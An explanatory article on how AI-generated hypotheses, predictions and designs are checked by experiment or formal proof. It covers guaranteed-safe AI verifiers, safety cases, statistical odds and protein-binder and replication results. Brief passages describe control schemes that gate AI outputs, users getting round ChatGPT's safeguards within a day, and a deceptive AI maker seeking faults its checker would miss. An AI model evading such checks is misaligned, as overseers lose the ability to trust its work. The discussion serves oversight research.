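# AI-generated hypotheses, predictions and designs that are checked by experiment rather than proof

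## What kinds of AI output can be tested but not proved?

AI systems now propose targets for new drugs, forecast the paths of storms, and design proteins and computer chips. People need to check these results before relying on them, and how they do so depends on the kind of result. If an AI system produces a mathematical theorem with a proof, a short computer program can check the proof line by line. No program can do this for a new drug, so chemists have to make it, and doctors have to give it to patients and see what happens.

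The difference between testing and proof matters for some proposals for using powerful AI safely. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that act in the world by themselves. Under these proposals, the AI instead produces an *artifact*, a result that people check before anyone uses it. The check may be a *formal proof*, a derivation that a small program can verify, showing that a statement follows from stated assumptions. Or it may be an *empirical check*, a test against the world, such as a laboratory measurement, a repeat of an earlier study, a field trial, or waiting to see whether a predicted event happens.

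### Handing over a result instead of acting

*The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) proposes dividing the work of capable AI among separate systems and people. Some models generate many proposals, other models criticise them, people guide the choice, and separate systems carry out the chosen plan within a budget and a deadline. The familiar alternative is a single agent that pursues a goal by making and carrying out a plan that others may be unable to read. Drexler thinks the division suits slow jobs that require many skills, such as developing a drug or building a factory, and sees no great problem with using a single agent for narrow tasks.

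The physicist Max Tegmark (2025) proposed in a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, that developers not deploy their most powerful neural networks at all. Instead, the networks would learn new algorithms and knowledge, then write what they learned into ordinary software that comes with a proof of correctness.

Part of the appeal is that nothing happens until a person accepts the artifact, and part is that people can check the artifact without trusting the system that made it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the second argument for proofs. A valid proof stays valid whatever the aims of the AI that found it, because even a very capable system cannot prove a falsehood. Finding a proof may take enormous effort, but checking one takes little computation, and Tegmark puts the length of a checker at about 300 lines of Python.

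How much control people keep is open to dispute. A commenter on Drexler's essay pointed out that choosing among finished proposals conveys very little information. Even if people could read four billion proposals, picking one would express only 32 bits of preference (four billion is about 2 to the power of 32), while a serious proposal runs to thousands of bytes, so nearly everything in the chosen plan would still come from the AI. The arithmetic is right, and it is a good reason to doubt that people shape a design by selecting it. Rejecting a bad design takes much less information, though, since one failed safety test can be enough to drop a drug.

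A person's signature is also weak evidence on its own that an AI output is correct. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, a framework for admitting AI work into safety-critical projects, Tan (2026) cites research in which experts relied too much on automated advice, just as novices did, and training alone did not prevent the resulting errors. Tan argues that a recorded approval gives an artifact authority without establishing that it is correct.

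### Hypotheses, predictions and designs

A hypothesis is a claim about how the world works. For example, an AI system might read the literature on a form of arthritis and conclude that a particular protein drives the inflammation, so a drug that blocks it should help. Biologists call such a protein a drug target. They test the hypothesis by blocking the protein in cells, then in animals, and finally in patients. Each step brings them closer to what people care about, which is whether patients get better.

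A prediction is a claim about what will happen, for example that a hurricane will cross the coast near a certain city on Thursday. Meteorologists can easily check this by waiting until Thursday and measuring how far the storm is from its forecast position. But people who must decide on Tuesday whether to evacuate can't wait for the result, so they have to rely on the forecaster's earlier record.

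A design is a plan for something that should do a job. If an AI system designs a protein to stick to a virus, a laboratory makes the protein and measures whether it sticks, though that is far from enough to show that it would work as a medicine. Proof can check only part of a computer chip's design. Engineers have long used automated provers to check a chip's logic against its specification, but they have to measure how hot the finished chip runs and how many copies come out of the factory with defects.

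Many engineering designs divide in the same way. Tan had an AI system write the program that defines the geometry of a wing spar, the beam that carries much of the load in an aircraft wing. The program passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. Conventional software then calculated the stresses, which looked favourable, but Tan did not count the stress criteria as passed. There was too little evidence that the calculated values had stopped changing significantly as the simulation's grid became finer, so the question was left to engineering judgement. Nobody built a spar and loaded it, and Tan does not claim that the structure is safe.

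Experiments can also mislead, because someone has to interpret the measurements. In 2023, researchers reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made dozens of new inorganic compounds, but critics later questioned whether it had identified them correctly. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, concludes that "success" there depended on trustworthy measurement of the products.

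The same survey ranks checks in eight tiers, based on whether passing guarantees that the claim is true and how easily an AI system could pass without being right. Proof assistants, programs such as Lean that check formal proofs, are at the top. Tests that a computer can run come next, followed by simulators and physical experiments. An AI system's opinion of its own work is at the bottom.

If a proof assistant accepts a proof, the formal statement is true, but a hypothesis can pass an experiment and still be false because, as Ding and colleagues put it, a correct number can come from a wrong mechanism. A drug can help patients for a reason unrelated to its proposed target, and a bad forecasting method will sometimes predict a storm correctly.

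There are fewer independent checks, even weak ones, than systems that need them. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems, most of them for computational work, and found that nine ran the whole cycle from idea to result and back on their own. Only one of the nine, a materials-discovery system called CAMEO that predates large language models, validated its results with physical experiments as part of that cycle.

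### Guaranteed-safe AI and its scale of verifiers

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the most developed version of the argument for checking before use. Guaranteed-safe AI is their name for a family of approaches that ask for a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee has three parts:

- a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings;
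- a *safety specification*, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, the procedure that establishes, with a stated strength, that the specification holds relative to the world model.

One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to refuse sequences that could be used to make pathogens or toxins. The world model describes how a molecule's structure relates to disease. The verifier has to show that the risk from each sequence stays below a fixed bound. The AI system never acts on the world directly, because the verifier must approve every output first.

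The hard part of the DNA example is the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people. Toxicity depends on facts about human cells, which researchers have to infer from data. Claims about drug targets, hurricanes and proteins also depend on facts inferred from data, which is the main reason people can test these claims but cannot prove them outright. Whether a proof relative to a model removes the need for experiments is a separate question.

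Verifiers differ in strength, and the paper places them on a scale of eleven levels.

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs whatever tests the testers think of |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills in a test template with random values, to cover more cases |
| 4 | Tries inputs, watches the responses, and adapts the next inputs to provoke a failure |
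| 5 | Does the same while also watching the system's internal states |
| 6 | Samples inputs by a method that would reach every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Combines this with guided search, starting where trouble seems likeliest |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much it has covered at any given time |
| 9 | Establishes an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero relative to the world model |
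| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

Ordinary testing falls at levels 1 to 5. A laboratory measurement on one protein design would be at level 1 or 2. Tests at these levels can reveal faults, but a clean result does not show how many remain. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT. Testers examined it for several months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

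Testers also have to assume that conditions in use will resemble those in the test. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without trouble, but if human drivers then get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, those miles are weaker evidence that the car is safe.

Levels 6 and 7 guarantee full coverage only eventually, which is little help to someone who must decide today. If a program has a million possible inputs, an engineer who stops after an hour at level 6 knows only that the method would eventually have tried them all. The engineer might know at level 8 that one per cent of the inputs remain untried, and at level 9 would have an upper limit on the chance of failure. This is why Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10. Their definition of guaranteed-safe AI also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit, so a system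 checked at level 6 or 7 might meet it without having what they call a strong guarantee.

The scale fits software better than medicine. Nobody can list every state of every patient over the next thirty years, so nobody can say what fraction of those states a drug trial has covered. A large trial yields a limit on the rate of harm that resembles level 9, but the limit holds only with a stated confidence and only for patients like the ones in the trial.

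Tan avoids the problem by not putting checks on a single scale. In his framework, automatic checks against a formal specification, statistical acceptance rules and human judgement each provide a different kind of guarantee and need their own evidence. This seems the better guide for artifacts that only experiments can check, because it keeps the assumptions behind each check visible.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on guaranteed-safe AI since mid-2024. Its original plan was partly to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that let AI systems produce formally verified artifacts, starting with cybersecurity. For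 scientific models, such as those of epidemics or the climate, Ammann expects that verification may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness. A checker might then show that the parts of an epidemic model do not contradict one another, but not that the model predicts the epidemic correctly.

### Safety cases

Proofs and test results become useful to a decision-maker as parts of a larger argument, which engineers call a *safety case*. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities by Dawn Song, Lan Xue, Max Tegmark and other AI scientists, describes safety cases as structured arguments for why a system poses an acceptably low level of risk. A safety case for an artifact is likewise a structured argument, with evidence, that the artifact is safe enough for a given use.

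The safety case for a drug might include chemistry, animal studies, trials, a plan to monitor patients, and the reasoning that connects all this to the claim that certain patients can take the drug at a certain dose. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to be responsible for making such a case. They accept empirical arguments, theoretical ones or both, as long as the case gives quantifiable guarantees.

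### The numbers behind a test

A safety case based on experiments depends on a few statistical quantities. In an invented example, an AI system gives a laboratory 200 claimed drug targets, of which 20 are real. The *base rate*, the share of good candidates in the set before any testing, is 10 per cent.

The laboratory runs the same experiment on every candidate. The experiment has a *power* of 80 per cent, meaning that it passes a real target 80 per cent of the time, so 16 of the 20 real targets pass. Its *false positive rate*, the chance that it passes a false target, is 5 per cent, so 9 of the 180 false targets also pass.

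| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| False targets | 9 | 171 | 180 |
| All candidates | 25 | 175 | 200 |

Of the 25 candidates that pass, 9 (36 per cent) are false. That is about seven times the false positive rate of 5 per cent, because false targets far outnumbered real ones at the start. People often mistake the false positive rate for the chance that a passed candidate is wrong.

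The 5 per cent usually comes from the convention of calling a result *statistically significant* when a result at least that strong would occur less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no real effect. A laboratory that runs its experiments properly and accepts only significant results therefore has a false positive rate of about 5 per cent.

An effect can be significant without being large or useful. Its magnitude is called the *effect size*. Blocking one protein might cut inflammation in cells by 2 per cent and blocking another might cut it by half, and with enough samples both results could be significant. Power also depends on effect size. The 80 per cent in the example applies to a particular experiment looking for effects of a certain size, and the same experiment could easily miss most targets with much smaller effects.

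## Does a formal proof remove the need for experiments?

Many computer chips contain a circuit that divides one 64-bit number by another. Testing all 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs would take about 10²² years at a billion pairs a second. In 2023, engineers reported that they had proved a design for such a circuit correct in seven and a half hours of computing. Their software proved that a mathematical description of the circuit always agrees with a mathematical description of the answers it should give.

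A formal proof shows that the specification holds in every case the model covers. For the division circuit, the model describes the circuit, the specification describes correct answers, and the cases are the pairs of inputs. Tegmark gives a similar example in which a neural network learned to add, an automated process turned what it had learned into Python code, and researchers proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training set.

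### What a proof leaves open

Someone who has a valid proof still needs to ask three things:

- Does the model match the world? A factory can make a chip with a broken wire, and a proof about the circuit's description does not apply to that chip.
- Does the specification say what people meant? If a specification for a drug only limits damage to the liver, a drug that damages the heart can satisfy it.
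- Do the checker and the hardware work?

CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code people write into instructions a processor can run. Its developers proved that most of its translation steps preserve the meaning of the program being compiled. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it alongside ten other compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool wrote random programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and compared what the compiled programs did. The results should have matched, so a difference meant that at least one compiler had a bug. Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, and every commercial compiler they tried produced wrong code within a few hours.

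CompCert had bugs too, including six in its front end, which first processes the source code. The developers had not proved the front end correct. One of these six bugs made a program give the wrong answer when it tested whether −1 was less than or equal to a number that could only be 0 or 1.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has room for a 16-bit number, but the model did not include this limit, so CompCert sometimes produced numbers that were too big to fit. The developers had assumed that the assembler, which processes CompCert's output, would catch such numbers, and it did.

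Yang and colleagues found none of the bugs in the proved part of CompCert that they had found in the same part of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, about six years of processor time had failed to make the latest development version produce wrong code. The proof seems to have removed a whole class of errors, and testing found errors that the proof did not cover. After the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the front end.

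Specifications can also be wrong in pure mathematics. Rute (2025), writing on a forum for users of the proof assistant Lean, recommends settling the formal statement of a theorem before anyone submits a proof, but warns that people may mistranslate the theorem when they write that statement.

Faulty checkers are probably a smaller worry, because people can use more than one. Comparator, a tool listed in the Lean software index Reservoir, checks a submitted proof against a given statement and a list of permitted axioms. It can also run the proof through a second checker, so a false proof would have to get past both.

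A proof about software normally assumes that memory keeps what the software stored there, but hardware can violate this assumption. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain memory cells on a vulnerable chip over and over until bits in nearby cells flip. Attackers can use this to steal cryptographic keys, even from correct software.

### Can people prove claims about physical systems?

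Tegmark and Omohundro hope that proofs will cover much more than software. They describe DNA synthesis machines and drones that would not operate without a proof of safety. Sceptics doubt that anyone will produce useful proofs of this kind soon. Their fullest argument, from 2024, has five premises.

A formal proof applies to a symbolic description, which a physical system matches only roughly. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check part of the landing computer's design for every permitted input. The check did not cover the parachute or the weather. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would leave most of the risk.

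Defenders reply that engineers already build safely on imperfect models. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. They also want world models to make cautious assumptions where possible. For example, a model of a bridge might assume that the steel is weaker than any sample engineers have measured. A proof that the modelled bridge stands would then also hold for the real one, provided its steel is at least that strong.

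Researchers can prove useful things about physical systems. In 2015, for example, they proved safety properties of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots about possible collisions, assuming that the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. But engineers learn how strong steel is and how fast aircraft climb by measuring them, and a proof that uses those values is only as reliable as the measurements.

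The next premise is that the most worrying dangers are too complicated to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require knowing what it does in a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says such proofs would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

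Proofs don't always need a full simulation. For example, a physicist can use the fact that energy stays the same to prove that a weight on a frictionless spring never moves beyond a certain distance, without calculating its path. But nobody knows a comparable law for toxicity.

A better reply is to prove something narrower. A DNA synthesis machine could refuse every sequence that lacks a regulator's digital signature, and engineers could try to prove that it obeys this rule without modelling the body. This makes sense for the machine, but the regulator would still need experimental evidence to determine what a sequence does in the body. That is the question that matters for a new drug, so the reply does not help there.

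Third, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede, even a perfect model needs data about the initial state of the system it describes. In 2024, scientists at Google published a map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole. It took up 1.4 petabytes, and people had checked only a few hundred of its roughly 57,000 cells by hand.

Defenders answer that a guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, which allows for missing data. Tegmark compares this to drug law, which bars companies from selling a drug without a quantitative safety bound. But drug companies get their bounds from clinical trials, so the comparison supports experiments as much as proofs. Sceptics add that a small probability is little reassurance when a single failure could be catastrophic, as with a machine that makes a dangerous virus one time in a hundred.

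The fourth premise is that AI will not solve these problems in time. The sceptics accepted in 2024 that AI would probably get better at finding proofs, but thought building models and specifications was harder. AI has since improved at proofs very quickly. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs. He had not imagined that within five years it would find the proofs itself.

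Finding proofs is therefore much less of an obstacle than it was. AI may speed up modelling too, but a model of a cell is itself a hypothesis, and people can only check it against real cells. I think this is the sceptics' strongest point.

Finally, a buyer with a correct proof about a machine still has to check that the proof describes the machine they received. The machine might have a manufacturing defect, or someone might have tampered with it. Defenders propose sensors that erase the machine's cryptographic keys if anyone tampers with it, but engineers would have to test those sensors too. Similarly, a chemist has to confirm that a batch of a drug contains the intended molecule.

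### Is checking easier than producing?

It seems natural to let AI produce results and have people check them, because checking often seems easier. Checking a finished sudoku takes much less time than solving one. Many computer scientists have a similar intuition from the P versus NP problem. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most experts believe that for some of them, no computer can find the solutions quickly, though nobody has proved it.

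NP doesn't support a general rule that checking is easier than producing, because it only includes problems whose solutions are easy to check. For example, anyone can write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running, but Alan Turing proved that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

Others reply that the checker does not have to accept every program. If it isn't clear that a program halts, the checker can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Similarly, an expert may need weeks to find a security hole in a piece of software, but once the expert explains it, other people can usually confirm it quickly by trying the attack. The critics answer that this works less well against a maker who wants to deceive, since such a maker will look for faults that the checker is likely to miss.

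*Program Analysis is Harder than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato) supports the optimists by showing mathematically that, in a precise sense, finding true statements about what a program does is harder than checking statements that someone else has supplied. This is a reason to ask the producer for a proof as well as a program. It does not reduce the work of deciding what to prove, and writing down exactly what a program should do can take as long as writing the program.

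Checking a result is easier when its producer can supply evidence that is easy to check and the checker can reject any result without it. Formal proofs meet both conditions. Drugs usually do not, because a chemist can't insist on a version of a molecule whose effects over thirty years are obvious. An AI system may design a drug candidate in far less time than doctors need to test it.

### What proofs offer that experiments do not

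When a proof is available, it covers every case in the model, while an experiment covers only the cases tested. A proof also has no sampling error. In the invented example of 200 drug targets, 9 false targets passed by chance, but a sound proof checker cannot accept a false theorem that way.

Proofs are also easy to recheck. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. There are 2ⁿ possible choices. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs a time of at least 2ᶜⁿ, for some fixed *c* greater than zero. The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm is at most a constant times *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which grows more slowly than *n*.

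OpenAI published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker version of its claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). A computer can check the proof, but people still had to make sure that the formal statement was the right one. Szeider did this within a day in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026). He did not judge the proof, but he confirmed that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. By then he could also point to a separate paper from Anthropic and simpler proofs by other researchers.

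A formal proof can greatly reduce how much people have to read to check a result. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) reports that, for another OpenAI release containing ten mathematical results, readers who want to check the translation into Lean have twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. By contrast, repeating a drug trial costs about as much as running it the first time.

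Writing a formal proof can still be laborious. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes a proof that relies on a computer being able to carry out a few simple operations quickly. This step was so obvious that he had left it out of his own account of the proof. Formalising it in Lean was very complicated, but somebody has to do this work only once.

A result that is easy to check is not necessarily useful, though. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2 to the power of 131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The proof settles a theoretical question but gives engineers no faster way to solve the problems they have.

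A proof also doesn't depend on trust in its author, as Tegmark and Omohundro argued. With an experiment, people have to either trust whoever ran it or run it again.

Researchers can also combine proofs. Yang and colleagues point out that a faulty compiler could undermine seL4, an operating-system kernel whose source code researchers have proved correct. If the compiler is also proved correct, the two proofs together cover the instructions that the processor runs, provided both use the same definition of what the code means.

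Test results are harder to combine than proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two components that back each other up. If each fails at most once in a thousand uses and their failures are independent, both will fail together at most once in a million uses. But the camera and the laser scanner on a self-driving car might each pass their tests and then both fail in the same fog.

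## How much does one successful experiment show?

In the invented example of 200 drug targets, more than a third of the candidates that passed the experiment were false, because few of the 200 were real. For any test and base rate, a simple rule gives the chance that a passing candidate is good. The AI-designed proteins that laboratories tested in 2026 are an example of how to use it.

These proteins are *binders*, which stick to a chosen target protein. Antibody drugs work by binding, and Biohub, a research organisation, says they make up about a quarter of new drug approvals in the United States. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI reported evidence of binding against five targets in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. A partner company made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9 per cent) bound, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*.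 GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, but specialist biology tools handled key steps.

### The odds rule

Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 of an AI system's designs, of which 11 per cent are good. The test has a power of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Of the 110 good designs, 99 pass. Of the 890 bad ones, about 44 pass. A design that passes therefore has about a 69 per cent chance of being good.

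If only 1 per cent of 1,000 designs are good, the same test passes nine of the ten good ones and about 50 of the 990 bad ones. A design that passes then has only about a 15 per cent chance of being good.

It is quicker to do this with odds, the number of good designs divided by the number of bad ones. The odds start at 110 to 890, or about 0.12. The test keeps 90 per cent of the good designs and 5 per cent of the bad ones, so it multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.05, which is 18:

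*odds after a pass = odds before the test × power ÷ false positive rate*

Statisticians call the odds before the test the *prior odds* and the odds afterwards the *posterior odds*. The multiplier, 18, is the *likelihood ratio* of a pass. Here the posterior odds are about 2.2 to 1, or a probability of about 69 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to failures. Only 10 per cent of good designs fail, against 95 per cent of bad ones, so a failure multiplies the odds that a design is good by about 0.1. An 11 per cent chance of being good falls to 1.3 per cent. The laboratory can therefore be much more confident in dropping designs that fail than in keeping those that pass.

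### Where the base rate comes from

The share of designs that bind varies a lot. Anthropic estimates that 10 to 15 per cent is typical, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* (2026). Biohub reported 36 to 88 per cent for small binders and 15 to 29 per cent for designs derived from antibodies.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which two Claude models received a long set of general instructions and the names of the targets. The models chose where on each target to bind, ran open-source design software and ranked 30 designs per target, with no human input into design decisions. Of 1,320 designs against 15 targets, 354 bound.

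Starting from a protein that already works is easier. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that OpenAI's models also redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies. Of 182 new versions, 128 still bound.

The table shows what a pass would mean for each set of designs, assuming that the test had 90 per cent power and a 5 per cent false positive rate, and that the share that bound was the true base rate.

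| Designs | Share that bound | Chance that a design which passes is good |
|---|---|---|
| Invented long shots | 1% | 15% |
| New binders, GPT-6.2 | 11% | 69% |
| New binders, Claude | 27% | 87% |
| Redesigned nanobodies, OpenAI | 70% | 98% |

The laboratories measured the pass rate, though, which is not quite the base rate because some bad designs pass and some good ones fail. If the test had these error rates, a pass rate of 10.9 per cent would mean only about 7 per cent of OpenAI's designs were good, and the chance that a passing design was good would fall from 69 to about 57 per cent.

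The real error rates may be lower than this. None of Claude's 90 designs against one target, a bacterial protein called MBP, bound to it. A test with a false positive rate of 5 per cent would wrongly pass four or five of them on average, and would pass none only about one time in a hundred. The tests of MBP were therefore probably more accurate than the example assumes. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a pass would multiply the odds that a design is good by 90, and a design from a set with an 11 per cent base rate would have a 92 per cent chance of being good.

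The average hit rate across targets can also be a poor guide to a new target. Claude's designs bound in 72 of 90 cases for TREM2 and in none for MBP. Computer scores did not reliably predict which targets would have low hit rates. The three targets with the lowest hit rates had typical scores of 0.68 to 0.70, while two of the successful ones scored 0.72. Finding the base rate for a new target may require testing some designs first.

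### What a second test adds

Passing a second test multiplies the odds by 18 again if its errors are independent of the first test's. A design from the set with an 11 per cent base rate then goes from a 69 per cent chance of being good to about 98 per cent. A design from the set with a 1 per cent base rate goes from 15 to 77 per cent, and needs a third pass to reach 98 per cent.

Independence here means that a bad design that passed the first test is no more likely than other bad designs to pass the second. If half of the bad designs that pass the first test also pass the second, the second pass multiplies the odds that a design is good by only 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, which raises the chance that it is good from 69 to 80 per cent.

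Shanehsazzadeh sent the designs to two companies that measured binding in different ways. Adaptyv Bio made each protein without living cells, fixed it to a sensor and washed the target over it. Twist Bioscience grew the proteins in human cells, with a piece of antibody attached. Neither company saw the other's data, and Adaptyv has confirmed that it did not know which Claude model had designed which protein.

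The two companies agreed on 1,099 of the 1,235 designs that both measured, or 89 per cent. Two independent tests with the error rates in the example would agree about 88 per cent of the time if 27 per cent of the designs were good. Other error rates could produce the same figure, so the match shows only that the example is realistic.

The agreement rate over all designs overstates how often a success at one company was repeated at the other, because most designs failed at both. The published figures imply that Twist confirmed roughly three-quarters of the designs that passed at Adaptyv.

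Testing in two laboratories doesn't remove every shared source of error. A sixteenth target, a form of the protein GDF-8, clumped together under test conditions and stuck to the sensors at both companies. The researchers noticed this and excluded all 120 designs against it. Otherwise, the same error could have made a design pass at both companies.

### The ceiling on convincing evidence

Power cannot be higher than 100 per cent, so passing a test with a false positive rate of 5 per cent can multiply the odds that a candidate is good by at most 20. If 1 per cent of candidates are good, a single pass raises a candidate's chance of being good to at most about 17 per cent. Raising the power from 90 to 100 per cent hardly helps. Laboratories gain much more by reducing the false positive rate.

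*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) applies this reasoning to the judgement that a result looks convincing, treating that judgement as a test. The test's power is the chance that a true result looks convincing, which is usually close to 1. Its false positive rate is the chance that a false result looks convincing. Generative AI raises the false positive rate, because developers train language models to produce text that people find plausible, and plausible text can be false.

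People tend to underestimate how often false results look convincing. In an example from Kamitani and Shirakawa, an observer sees a detailed output, thinks of it as one possibility among a million, and so treats it as multiplying the odds that the claim is true by 900,000. If the system produces a convincing output one time in 50 even when the claim is false, the correct multiplier is 45. If the researcher also tried 20 independent analyses and reported the best, it drops to 2.7. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the gap between perceived and actual evidence "phantom evidence".

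If false results look convincing one time in 50, looking convincing can multiply the odds that a result is true by at most 50. Polishing the output does not raise that limit, because it adds no information to what is already in the data. Asking an AI system to grade the output does not help either, unless the grader has independent information. Ding and colleagues mention a chemistry system called ChemCrow, whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably separate correct from flawed results when it acted as its own evaluator.

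The paper's main example is software that reconstructs what a person is looking at from their brain activity. Modern image generators make realistic pictures even when the brain signal contributes almost nothing. Kamitani and Shirakawa suppose that a genuine reconstruction looks realistic 95 per cent of the time and a spurious one 90 per cent of the time. Realism therefore multiplies the odds that a reconstruction is genuine by only 1.06. A better test is to use the reconstruction to pick out the true picture from 100 candidates. This might succeed 90 per cent of the time with a genuine reconstruction and 1 per cent with a spurious one, so success multiplies the odds by 90.

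These numbers are illustrative, but the problem occurs in practice. A reanalysis of one published study found that reconstructions scored about 75 per cent on a test where guessing would score 50, because the test used the same image features that the software had been built to match. The reconstructions did little better than chance on an independent measure. Kamitani and Shirakawa disclose that they helped write this reanalysis and that it was still under review.

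Their remedy is to run the whole procedure in cases where the claim is known to be false and count how often the claim still looks convincing. Twist ran a similar check on the proteins. One design against a Nipah virus protein seemed to bind weakly in Twist's tests, but the same signal appeared with an unrelated protein that the design had no reason to bind. Adaptyv also detected no binding, so Shanehsazzadeh counted the design as a failure.

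The ceiling on how much a successful check can raise the odds is a bigger problem for written hypotheses than for proteins. A fluent description cannot make a protein bind. Measuring the protein in a laboratory also gives new information about the world, which reading an AI's argument does not. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite a study in which reviewers took 32 per cent of AI-written scientific abstracts for genuine ones. At that rate, a reviewer's judgement that an abstract is genuine can multiply the odds that it is by about three at most.

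### What happens when scientists repeat published experiments

Researchers have tested how reliable one successful experiment is by repeating published studies with new data. The largest recent effort is Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), which the US defence research agency DARPA funded from 2019. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports SCORE's replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. The papers were published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics to psychology.

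The replication teams used the original materials where they could, registered their plans in advance and had other researchers review them. The median statistical power of the replications was 99.6 per cent, assuming that the true effects were as large as the original studies had reported.

The most common standard for replication is a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. By this standard, 49.3 per cent of papers replicated. A paper with several claims could count as a partial success. Another 9.7 per cent of papers gave a significant result with a different pattern, and 40.4 per cent showed no significant effect. When each claim was counted separately, 55.1 per cent replicated.

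Tyner and colleagues also found that the median effect, measured as a correlation where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. They expected some decline even among true effects because they had selected only positive findings to replicate.

The success rate also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen measures and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent, with a median of 49.3. The most generous measure tests whether the old and new data combined still show an effect. Because the original result counts towards the total, this is reasonable only if nobody selected that result for being positive. Measures that compare effect sizes were among the strictest, and some count a replication as a failure even if it finds a larger effect than the original.

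Earlier projects found similar or lower replication rates. The psychology project, published in 2015, repeated 100 studies and matched the original results 39 per cent of the time (New York Times, 2026). The cancer biology project, published in 2021, repeated 50 experiments on animals and human cells, and fewer than half of the results held up.

The odds rule suggests two possible explanations for these figures. Suppose for simplicity that the half of SCORE's papers that replicated were right and the rest were wrong, so the odds after the original experiment were 1 to 1. If that experiment multiplied the odds by 18, they were 1 to 18 before it, and only about 5 per cent of the hypotheses that scientists tested were true. Alternatively, the original experiments may have been much weaker evidence than they seemed. Researchers who try several analyses and publish the one that works have a higher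 false positive rate than the official 5 per cent. If the true rate were 30 per cent, a pass would only triple the odds, and 25 per cent of the tested hypotheses would have been true.

Both explanations probably contribute. There is clear evidence that journals favour positive results. SCORE researchers looked at every result in 200 of the papers, and about 90 per cent were statistically significant.

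### Cheaper ways to check a paper

Replication is expensive, so SCORE also tried quicker checks, which the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises. For 143 papers, researchers repeated the original analysis on the original data. They got exactly the same result for 54 per cent and at least roughly the same for 74 per cent. For 100 other papers, independent analysts analysed the original data in their own way, and 74 per cent of their analyses led to the original conclusion.

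These checks reuse the same data, so they can find mistakes in the analysis but not a fluke in the data. SCORE found that its different measures of credibility were only weakly related, so a paper that passes one check may well fail another.

For AI systems that do research, rerunning the code is the easiest check to offer, but even a perfect rerun would not show whether the result holds in new data. Code was released for 83 per cent of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run were released for only 38 per cent.

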